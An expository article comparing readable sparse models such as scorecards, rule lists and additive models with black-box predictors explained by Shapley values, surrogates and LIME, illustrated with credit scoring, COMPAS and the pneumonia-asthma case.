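# Interpretable sparse models versus black-box predictors: how far feature-importance scores can be trusted as explanations

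## What is being compared, and what "important" can mean

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand the predictions of statistical models. Much of the field concerns the choice between two kinds of model. Some models are small enough for a person to read and work out their predictions by hand. Others are too complicated for that, so their users run a second procedure that scores each input, and treat the scores as an account of which inputs mattered. The choice has practical consequences in lending, medicine and criminal justice, where predictions feed into decisions about particular people, who may ask for reasons.

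### One refusal, explained in two ways

Suppose a lender refuses an application for a loan secured on the applicant's home. One way to decide such cases is with a scorecard, a short list of conditions that each add or subtract a few points. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, describe an algorithm that builds scorecards from data, and one of their cards predicts default in five lines:

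| Condition on the credit record | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate of 79 or below | 3 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or below | 3 more |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts | 2 |
| Latest credit inquiry 0 months ago, or date missing | 2 |
| Inquiry date missing | −4 |

An applicant with an external estimate of 68, ten satisfactory accounts and an inquiry this month scores 10, which the card converts to an 86.8% risk of default. With thirteen satisfactory accounts, the score would be 8 and the risk 75.5%. The applicant can check this arithmetic, which both determines the refusal and explains it.

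The card comes from data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a public competition. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines, with 23 measurements on each and a record of whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. About half of these borrowers did, far more than in an ordinary loan portfolio, which is why the card's percentages are so high. The card is also not quite as transparent as it looks, because the external risk estimate, worth six of the ten possible points, is itself a summary score from the credit bureau. A reader can see how much that score counts but not how it was calculated.

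A lender with a more complicated model has no such card to give. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulate such a lender in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. Its model uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the previous ones. One refused applicant has an account at least 90 days overdue and uses 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The explanation compares this applicant with 50 others who narrowly passed, then divides the difference in predicted risk among six parts of the credit record using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total among contributors. The difference is measured in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. A gap of 1.76 means that the applicant's predicted odds are nearly six times those of a typical member of the comparison group.

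| Part of the record | Against 50 random narrow passes | Against the 50 most similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Credit cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of the credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

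The main reason for the refusal is missed payments in the first column and revolving credit in the second, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The random group used 53% of its available credit on average, the same as the applicant, so credit use could not account for the gap. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but that group used only 27% of its credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the switch was unusually large, but the leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants they examined. US law does not settle which column is right. Regulation B, the rule on credit refusals, requires reasons that relate to the factors actually considered or scored, and its official interpretations describe more than one comparison group.

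### Models, errors and explanations

*Features* are the inputs a model uses to make a prediction, such as credit limit, age and months since the last missed payment. *Tabular* data have one row per case and one column per feature.

A training procedure fits the model to past cases with known outcomes. The model's error on those cases is its *training error*, and its error on cases not used for fitting is its *test error*. Test error is more reliable because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training cases, which is called overfitting.

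Studies in this field often report accuracy as an *AUC*, the chance that the model scores a random positive case (a defaulter, say) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A five-line scorecard by Liu and colleagues for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant has an AUC of 0.854 on its training cases and 0.853 on its test cases, so it has hardly overfitted. On the FICO data, Sudjianto and Burakov's boosted trees reach a test AUC of 0.78 to 0.81. A good model can have an AUC below 1 because outcomes may depend partly on chance. In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the formula for default themselves, and even that exact formula reaches only about 0.87.

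Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a *black box* as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. By the second part of this definition, even a five-line scorecard is a black box if a lender keeps it secret. An *inherently interpretable* model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it. With tabular data the usual restriction is *sparsity*, meaning few features, rules or terms, which Rudin justifies by arguing that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Interpretability is a matter of degree. Even a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results, becomes hard to interpret once it has many features and interactions, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out in *General Pitfalls of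 Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. By far the most common methods credit the prediction to individual features, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). Such an account can misdescribe the model, which a scorecard cannot do because it is itself the model. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish *predictive accuracy*, how well the model captures the data, from *descriptive accuracy*, how well the explanation captures the model. An explanation with high descriptive accuracy is called *faithful*.

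A faithful remark may still leave out too much to be useful. Chen and colleagues cite messages in which a credit agency praises a customer for using less than 30% of the available credit and warns the same customer that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. They call the messages seemingly contradictory. The customer could satisfy both by opening more accounts and leaving them idle, but can't tell from either message how much each point counts.

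### Why features overlap

Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For example, people with higher incomes usually get higher credit limits. Hospitals measure C-reactive protein and the sedimentation rate of red blood cells with separate tests and record them in separate columns, but the same inflammation raises both.

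Credit records are full of such overlaps. Financial trouble may lead the same person to miss payments, apply for several loans in a short time and use cards heavily. Other overlaps are arithmetic. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so any two of these figures determine the third, and Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat all three as a single block. Molnar and colleagues consider dependent features usually unavoidable in machine learning. They also warn that a correlation coefficient near zero does not prove independence, because it measures only straight-line relations and can miss a strong curved one.

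### Three questions behind one word

When features overlap, people who read an importance score may take "this feature is important" to answer any of three questions.

A feature can be important in the sense that a particular fitted model uses it, whether or not the model is any good. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict a random number from 20 random features unrelated to it, and the model overfitted. Scores that track what goes into the predictions showed that the model used many of the features. A score based on how much shuffling a feature's values increases test error indicated that none of them were relevant. Both results were correct, because the model did use the features even though they were useless for predicting the target.

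"Important" can mean that a feature carries information about the outcome. This is a property of the population from which the cases come, and any single model is only a means of measuring it. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, stress that a score may accurately describe a model's reliance on a feature and still misstate the feature's predictive value. They also distinguish the value a feature has on its own, which matters to a clinic that can afford only one cheap test, from the value it adds to all the other features, which matters to a clinic deciding whether to add another test.

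The two values can differ widely. Sudjianto and Burakov estimated how much each part of the FICO record reveals about default, on a scale where 0 means it reveals nothing. The number and mix of a borrower's accounts scored 0.24 alone, but 0.04 once the rest of the record was known. The stand-alone values of all six parts sum to 1.83, more than the 1.32 for the whole record, because the sum counts shared information more than once.

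A feature can be important in the sense that changing it would change the outcome in the world. Murdoch and colleagues place this causal question outside interpretable machine learning, which mostly describes relationships in observational data. A model built to predict will use anything associated with the outcome, including its consequences. To show this, Molnar and colleagues generated data from a known causal structure and fitted a linear model with five features. The model explained 94% of the variance. Its five coefficients had absolute values between 0.32 and 0.34, and one was negative. Three of the five features did not cause the outcome, so changing them would have changed the prediction but not the outcome.

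The answers to these questions can differ widely, even for a simple model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model to health survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model does not use body mass index, so a score that answers the first question must give it zero. But body mass index is correlated with features in the model, especially waist size, and a score that accounts for those correlations gave it a nonzero value. On the third question, the model predicts a *lower* risk of death for people with higher blood pressure and larger waists, but doctors would not recommend raising either on that basis. A likely explanation for the prediction is that serious illness often lowers both.

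Chen and colleagues think the right kind of score depends on its purpose. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model, so the score should be "true to the model". A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a cancer drug cares little about any one model and wants a score "true to the data". This distinction is useful, but it covers only the first two questions. In their lending test, the researchers ranked each applicant's features by importance, set the top ones to their average values one after another, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. This is a fair test of what changes the model's predictions, but the data could not show whether an applicant who made those changes would be more likely to repay.

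### An example with known answers

On real data nobody knows the true answers to the last two questions, which makes a wrong score hard to catch. An artificial example avoids the problem. Take three features, X1, X2 and X3, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, as two blood markers of one inflammation might, and X3 is independent of both. The outcome is

Y = X1 + X2 + 0.7 X3 + noise,

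where the noise has variance 4 and is unrelated to the features. A correlation of 0.9 is high, but researchers do test such cases: it is the strongest of the three levels in the simulations of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen.

The best possible model is the equation without its noise term. Its predictions have a variance of 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.9) + 0.7² = 4.29. The 2 × 0.9 term comes from the correlation between X1 and X2. Because they tend to be high or low together, their sum varies more than the sum of two unrelated features would. Adding the noise brings the variance of Y to 8.29, so the best model explains 4.29/8.29, or about 52%, which is the most any method can explain, however complicated.

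If the equation also describes what causes Y, raising X1 by one unit while holding X2 and X3 fixed raises Y by one unit, and the same is true of X2. The information X1 carries about Y is harder to state in a single number, because X2 carries most of the same information. Which variables a model uses depends on which model the training procedure happens to produce. A model that relied on X1 alone for the information they share would predict nearly as well as one that used both.

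### Three positions

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, rather than black boxes with separate explanations. Murdoch and colleagues allow for a complicated model when the relationship in the data is complicated, with post-hoc methods to extract what the model has learned. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if no one can see how it works.

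## The case for models that can be read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, builds small predictive models for courts, hospitals and power companies. She argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations added, and she gives five reasons. First, people wrongly assume that readable models must be less accurate. Second, explanations do not match what the black box computes. Third, even correct explanations leave out too much. Fourth, users cannot easily combine a black box's output with facts from outside the database. Fifth, complicated models give people more chances to make mistakes. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and some apply only to certain black boxes or kinds of explanation.

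### A trade-off drawn without data

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated its call for proposals on explainable AI with a chart on which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart has no units on either axis and no data behind it. She argues that logistic regression (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability) and short lists of rules often predict about as well as boosted trees and neural networks on carefully prepared tabular data in which each feature means something on its own. Publishing habits make this hard to see, because reviewers tend to reject papers that report little or no gain, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method thoroughly and its rivals carelessly.

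The organisers of FICO's competition on home-equity loans shared DARPA's assumption and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model, which won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes performed no better on those data.

One dataset cannot settle a general question, and Rudin has since qualified her answer. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) deny that accuracy generally trades off against interpretability, but concede that it "almost always" trades off against sparsity, particularly in extremely small models. Both can be true because a model can be readable without being tiny. But readable models of tabular data are usually sparse, so the concession applies to many of the models in dispute. Only benchmarks can show how large the loss of accuracy is.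 Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect a small one: where many different models fit the data about equally well, some are probably simple.

### When the explanation is a second model

Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly would be equivalent to it and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong on 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor, by extension, the black box.

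This argument applies to one kind of explanation, the *surrogate*, which is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. Agreement of 90% can be even worse than it sounds. Suppose a lender's black box refuses 10% of applicants. A surrogate that predicts approval for everybody agrees with it 90% of the time but is wrong about every refused applicant, and those are the applicants who want reasons. However, the lender has both models, so it could check whether they agree about a particular applicant and withhold the explanation when they differ. Because the lender can detect the 10% of cases where the surrogate fails, they need not undermine the rest.

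Two models can make the same prediction from different features, so checking that their predictions agree does not show that they use the same ones. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not appear to be linear. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race, a linear model could attribute to race the nonlinear effects of age and criminal history that it cannot fit. ProPublica's model might then predict the scores well while relying on a feature that COMPAS does not use.

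The 90% argument does not apply to Shapley values because they are not surrogates. By construction, the features' scores add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and a chosen baseline. A critic therefore has to argue that the scores are ambiguous or that they leave out too much. They were ambiguous for the refused loan applicant, whose main reason for refusal changed with the comparison group.

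A small example shows how much they can leave out. Two lenders score applicants on missed payments and high card balances. The table gives the extra risk each lender's model predicts, compared with an applicant with neither problem.

| Applicant has | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments only | 0 | 0.5 |
| High card balance only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For an applicant with both problems, each problem has a Shapley value of 0.5 at both lenders. At lender A, the problem counted first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders. At lender B, each adds 0.5 in either order. The scores are exact and identical, but paying off the card would remove all of the extra risk at lender A and only half of it at lender B.

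Rudin makes the same complaint about heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that a neural network relied on. One network's maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same on a picture of a dog, so they showed which parts the network used but not how it used them. Rudin also criticises *counterfactual* explanations, such as telling an applicant that $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings would have secured the loan. This may be true of the model, but it does not tell the applicant whether a better-paid job would also have been enough, and the lender rarely knows which change the applicant would find easier. An applicant with a five-line scorecard could work out which changes would have secured the loan and which of them would be easiest to make.

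### Outside information and typing errors

According to Rudin, COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to combine that with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. More generally, a doctor or judge who knows something relevant must work out whether the model already includes it, directly or through a related feature, before deciding how much to adjust the prediction. Anyone can check this on a short scorecard. A published list of inputs would also help, though less, by showing that the seriousness of the charge was missing.

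The more items a model requires, the more likely it is that someone will enter one incorrectly. COMPAS can require more than 130. If clerks get each item wrong 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of 130-item forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). Rudin says only that more than half would. At the same error rate, about 9% of nine-item forms and 3% of three-item forms would contain a mistake.

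These figures overstate the advantage of short forms, because a form with a mistake does not always produce a wrong prediction. One wrong answer can reverse the prediction from a three-item form but may hardly change the score on a 130-item form. The complaint is also about manual data entry, which is not specific to black boxes. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, mention a fully published nine-factor score that officials have miscalculated in serious criminal trials, and suggest that computers could fill in the items from electronic records. A computer could do that for a black box too, but a readable model also lets the defendant find the mistake.

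COMPAS is also an awkward example for a case against complexity. Rudin says its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so it is a black box only because it is secret. Publishing it would fix most of its problems. Rudin replies that secrecy and complexity reinforce each other, since a competitor could easily reverse-engineer a secret model with only a few features.

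### Finding the best short list of rules

Angelino and colleagues, who include Rudin, set out to learn whether a readable model could match COMPAS. They used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people whom officials in Broward County, Florida, had assessed with COMPAS before trial, and predicted who would face a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, divided the records into ten parts and learned a list of rules from nine of them at a time, keeping the tenth for testing. In seven of the ten runs it produced these rules, give or take their order:

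1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The other three runs added a similar rule for defendants aged 23 to 25. On average, the lists correctly predicted about 66.5% of test cases, and COMPAS about 66.0%. Neither is impressive, since predicting that no defendant would face a new charge would have been right 54% of the time.

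The comparison with COMPAS favours the rules in two ways. CORELS learned from Broward County's own records, whereas COMPAS is an expert-designed tool that courts use across the country. COMPAS also scores people from 1 to 10, and the researchers reduced those scores to yes or no. They also tested eight other methods, including random forests (which average many decision trees), and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This supports their case, but less than it might, because they left most of these methods on default settings and gave them coarse features, such as age in broad bands, which left out detail that a flexible model might have used.

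Readability did not make the predictions fair. No optimal list used race, even when the researchers offered it as a feature. Yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Because the list was so short, the researchers could suggest why. The Black defendants tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes on record, against 2.6 for white defendants. People can still disagree about whether a court should count age and past crimes, but they can see that the list uses them.

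To build such a list, CORELS looks for the one with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of a rule. At the price used here, 0.005, each extra rule has to correct at least half a percentage point of the training cases, or about 31 people. A three-rule list with a training error of 33.5% scores 0.335 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.350. A ten-rule list would have to bring the error below 30% to beat it.

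Most programs that build decision trees are *greedy*. They choose the single question that best separates the cases, then the best question within each resulting group, and never revisit earlier choices. This is fast, but it doesn't search for the best overall tree and can miss patterns that depend on two features together. Suppose an illness affects people who have exactly one of two genes, and each gene is present in half the population, independently of the other. Knowing about either gene alone leaves the risk at 50%, so neither gene scores well as a first question. A greedy program will instead choose some third feature that correlates slightly with the illness by chance, and may grow a large and useless tree. A program that compares whole trees finds the right one, which needs only four end points.

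CORELS had about 122 candidate rules for the Florida data, and there are about 25 billion ways to choose five of them in order, too many to compare one by one. It instead uses *branch and bound*, a method that rules out whole families of lists at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.350, and the first rule of another list misclassifies 36% of all defendants. Later rules apply only to people the first rule hasn't classified, so they cannot correct those mistakes, and CORELS can discard every list that starts with that rule. On average, it evaluated only about 26 million partial lists. It found the best list within about a second and took the rest of a minute to prove that no other list in its search space was better.

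That proof covers only the training data and one family of models, and it does not guarantee better predictions. On the Florida data, the greedy programs were about as accurate as the exact search. The proof helps people work out why a model predicts badly. When a greedy tree does, they can't tell whether the program searched poorly or no small tree predicts well. After an exact search, they know that they need longer lists, other kinds of model or better data.

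The drawback is computing time, which grows quickly as the penalty for each rule, λ, falls. On records of New York police stops, Angelino and colleagues needed 0.6 seconds with λ at 0.04 and nearly 27 minutes with λ at 0.0025. But solvers have improved a great deal. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, use graphics processors to examine many branches at once while looking for the best linear or logistic model with a fixed number of features. They tested their program on artificial data in which features had a correlation of 0.9, which makes the search harder because many different sets of features fit almost equally well. It proved optimality in every reported case. It took 101 seconds to find the best ten of 16,000 features for a logistic model. OKGLM, the leading open-source solver before it, took over two hours on that problem, and the commercial solver Gurobi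 had not finished after three hours. The slowest case, which had only 500 features but also only 500 rows of data, took 72 minutes.

### Scorecards with whole-number points

Doctors have used scorecards for decades, often without fitting them to data. A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS2, a stroke-risk score: one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. The predicted risk rises from 1.9% with no points to 18.2% with six.

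People usually make such a card from data by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its coefficients. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, show that plain rounding can remove features with small but real effects, because it turns every coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5 into zero. They also show that multiplying all the coefficients first, so that the largest becomes 5, keeps more of the features but makes the predicted risks too extreme. A card may then rank people well but give them the wrong risk percentages, which is a serious fault if a doctor uses those percentages to decide on treatment.

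Ustun and Rudin's algorithm, RiskSLIM, chooses features and points together. Its objective resembles that of CORELS, with a penalty for each feature the card uses, but it replaces the share of mistakes with the *logistic loss*, which grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened. The points must be whole numbers, say from −5 to 5, which makes the problem hard because the program can't reach the best answer by adjusting them continuously.

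RiskSLIM avoids this difficulty by replacing the curved loss with flat surfaces that touch it from below. The simplified problem is much easier to solve, and because the surfaces never rise above the true loss, its minimum is a lower bound on the score of every possible card. The program raises this bound by adding surfaces where needed, and it divides the possible cards into regions that it can search or discard. When the bound equals the score of the best card found so far, that card is optimal.

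On six public datasets, with at most five features per card, RiskSLIM had the best or joint-best test AUC on five. For spam e-mail it reached 0.928, against 0.620 for plain rounding and 0.875 for rescaling before rounding. For predicting rearrest after prison, giving every chosen feature plus or minus one point did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.698 against RiskSLIM's 0.699. But that card's predicted risks were off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for RiskSLIM's. Within the 20 minutes that Ustun and Rudin allowed, the program proved its card optimal on only two of the six datasets, so better cards might have existed for the other four.

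### Adding up curves

A scorecard turns each measurement into a few steps, so that age, for instance, may count only as above or below 75. A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, gives each feature a curve of any shape. The prediction is

baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …,

where f₁ is the curve for the first feature, and so on. When the outcome is yes or no, the sum is the log odds. Nobody would work it out in their head, but a reader can look at every curve, and each one shows everything that its feature does to the prediction.

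Statisticians used to fit these curves with splines, which are smooth pieces of curve joined end to end. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) compared the available methods in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* and got the best results on data with few or moderately many features by using large numbers of shallow trees. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*, builds on that finding. The program starts with flat curves. It fits a very small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, shrinks the result, perhaps to a hundredth of its size, and adds it to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then repeats the cycle for thousands of rounds. It runs this whole process on random resamples of the data and averages the curves. It can also add a few terms for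 pairs of features that matter in combination, which a reader can view as heat maps. At the end, each curve is a lookup table, and the trees are no longer needed.

The tiny steps matter when features overlap, as X1 and X2 do in the artificial example (each has a coefficient of 1, and their correlation is 0.9). Suppose the curves are straight lines. A program that fitted X1 as fully as it could before turning to X2 would give X1 a coefficient of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which includes most of X2's effect, and X2 would get only 0.19 in that first pass. If the program took the features in the opposite order, the two numbers would swap. With steps a hundredth of the size, X1 gets 0.019 on its first turn and X2 gets 0.0188, and over many rounds both approach their true value of 1, so the order hardly matters. Equal sharing is right here, but if only X1 affected Y, X2 would still get a nonzero coefficient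 in the early rounds, which is one reason to be careful about reading the curves as facts about the world.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for looking at such curves comes from a study of pneumonia in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and send the others home with antibiotics. About 10% of pneumonia patients died, according to slides by Caruana (2017), who worked on the problem. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one dataset a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same patients produced the strange rule that people with asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia.

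The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept their death rate low. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and worried that it had also learned other dangerous ones that no rule had revealed. They chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy.

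Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with pair terms, the forerunner of the EBM, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its graphs clearly showed the asthma effect, along with similar false benefits for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which probably had the same cause. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. These models used the methods of 2015, so the comparison is little guide to how an additive model would perform against today's best. Caruana and colleagues did not share Rudin's view of the trade-off. They introduced their work by saying that intelligible models often had significantly worse accuracy, and offered theirs as an exception.

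The asthma case is strong evidence against relying on accuracy alone. Asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so learning the false benefit of asthma would have raised a model's test score. The case is weaker evidence against post-hoc explanation, because a good importance score might also have revealed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Rudin concedes this point about a similar case, in which a neural network that read chest X-rays relied on the word "portable", which identified the machine rather than the illness. Rudin writes that either an interpretable model or an explanation would have exposed the problem.

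The additive model has two advantages over a score for one patient. Doctors can inspect all of its terms, including ones they had no reason to suspect, and they can repair it by deleting or redrawing a graph. If they removed asthma from the data before training, correlated features such as chronic lung disease could pick up its false benefit, so it is safer to leave asthma in and edit the graph afterwards. At both stages, somebody had to know enough medicine to see that the graph was wrong, so a false benefit that looked plausible would have gone unnoticed.

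### Manholes in New York

Rudin came to favour readable models while working with Con Edison, New York's electricity company, to predict which manholes were most likely to catch fire, explode or give off smoke. The data included engineers' free-text notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Far larger gains came from seeing what a model had learned, finding errors in the data, and correcting them before fitting the next model. The most accurate models at the end of this process were sparse.

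In *Report cards for manholes*, Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2009) describe a tool that produced a profile of each manhole, so that Con Edison's experts could judge whether its place in the ranking made sense. The experts' comments helped the team remove outliers and features that seemed predictive but were not. The company had asked for a model that was intuitive as well as accurate.

This claim is more interesting than the one about fixed datasets because it makes readability a cause of accuracy, but it is also harder to test. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and no second team worked through the same records with a black box and importance scores. Such a team might have found many of the same errors. Still, the project shows why a benchmark, which fixes the data at the start, could miss much of a readable model's value.

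### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin gives a commercial explanation for why courts keep paying for COMPAS even if readable models are often as good. A company can charge for each use of a secret formula but not for three rules that fit on a card, and it does not suffer the consequences when a mistake in the formula keeps someone in prison. In Rudin's reading, European data-protection law does not help much, because it requires an explanation but does not clearly require an accurate one. Rudin therefore proposes two rules for discussion.

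The stricter rule would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Governments or charities could pay developers of interpretable models a lump sum and publish the results. Rudin admits that if regulators applied the rule too widely, companies might stay away from fields where machine learning would do some good.

A regulator would also have to decide what "equally well" means. In the Florida study, each test group had about 690 people, and the accuracy of both CORELS and COMPAS typically varied by nearly two percentage points between groups. A single test of that size could not distinguish a readable model that matched COMPAS from one that was two points worse. A company also could not prove that no equally good readable model existed. An exact solver can determine this for one family of models and one set of features, but someone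 might later find better features.

Rudin's milder rule would let companies use a black box but make them report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy the secrecy or complexity gained them, and companies would have to try the alternative. Nobody would need to prove that a good readable model did not exist. But the company would be building a competitor to its own product, and could satisfy the rule with a careless one. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to prevent this, which seems optimistic unless outsiders can get the same data and try to do better.

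## Two defences of black-box models

Under Rudin's proposals, a company would have to justify using a black-box model. Defenders of these models offer two different justifications. The first is that the most accurate model is also the best source of information about the world, so researchers should build it first and study it afterwards. The second is that doctors and lenders can rely on a model nobody understands if careful tests have shown that it works.

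### Accuracy first, then information

Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, spent thirteen years as a consultant before joining the University of California, Berkeley, where academic statistics dismayed him. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), he complained that most statisticians assumed an equation for how nature had produced their data, estimated its coefficients, and then read them as facts about nature. He objected that such conclusions are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly.

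One of Breiman's examples was a study of professors' salaries. A statistician fitted a linear equation with gender and 25 other features and found that the coefficient for gender was statistically significant. Readers accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had established that salaries followed a linear equation. The usual tests of fit might not have helped. When Breiman simulated a problem with seven features, those tests rejected a linear model only when the true relation was extremely curved.

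Breiman wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." He preferred to judge a model by how well it predicted cases held back from fitting. He argued that the better a model predicts, the more closely it imitates nature, and the more researchers can trust what else they learn from it.

His main illustration used 19 features from the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. The table shows how often each model was wrong.

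| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 features | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, features 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, feature 12 alone | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression, feature 17 alone | 19.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 features | 12.3% |
| Random forest, feature 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% |

The logistic regression relied most on features 7 and 11, judging by its coefficients, but a model with only those two did worse than predicting that everyone would survive. The random forest's importance scores were highest for features 12 and 17, which are highly correlated. Either one alone gave the forest most of its accuracy, and using both did no better than using one.

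So the more accurate model led Breiman to more useful features, but the table also partly supports Rudin. Once the forest had identified feature 12, a logistic regression using only that feature beat the one using all 19 and came within 3.4 percentage points of the forest, a difference of about five patients. The forest's advantage over the original 19-feature regression was about eight patients.

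A forest can also show patterns that a logistic regression with a single coefficient for each variable would miss. Breiman used a forest to measure how similar 345 liver patients were to each other, and found that those with severe malfunction formed two groups, one with high results on three blood tests and one with low results.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts much of this criticism of linear equations but rejects Breiman's claim that simple models are generally less accurate. Breiman had compared forests with single trees on ten datasets. The forests made fewer errors on all ten, cutting the error rate from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast cancer but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. Rudin points out that the trees came from CART, a greedy program that Breiman helped write in 1984, and that computers can now find much better small trees.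 If a readable model is as accurate as a forest, Breiman's argument is no reason to prefer the forest.

Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company now called FICO, made a similar point in the discussion printed with Breiman's article. Hoadley had built a scorecard with 27 features and 162 point values that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception and that in credit rating interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He described a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks, fitted small trees to the networks' predictions and showed clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" the manager said. Those trees were surrogates meant to reassure people, the practice Rudin most objects to.

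### Explaining any model from the outside

Methods published in 2016 and 2017 made explaining a black box much more systematic. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). To explain one applicant's refusal, LIME invents many similar applicants by varying the features, and asks the black box for a prediction on each. It then fits a linear model with few features to those predictions, giving more weight to invented applicants who closely resemble the real one. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

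(sum over invented cases z of w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²) + (penalty for complexity),

where f is the black box and w(z) is larger for cases closer to the applicant. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Real outcomes play no part in this step, so LIME describes the model and not the world.

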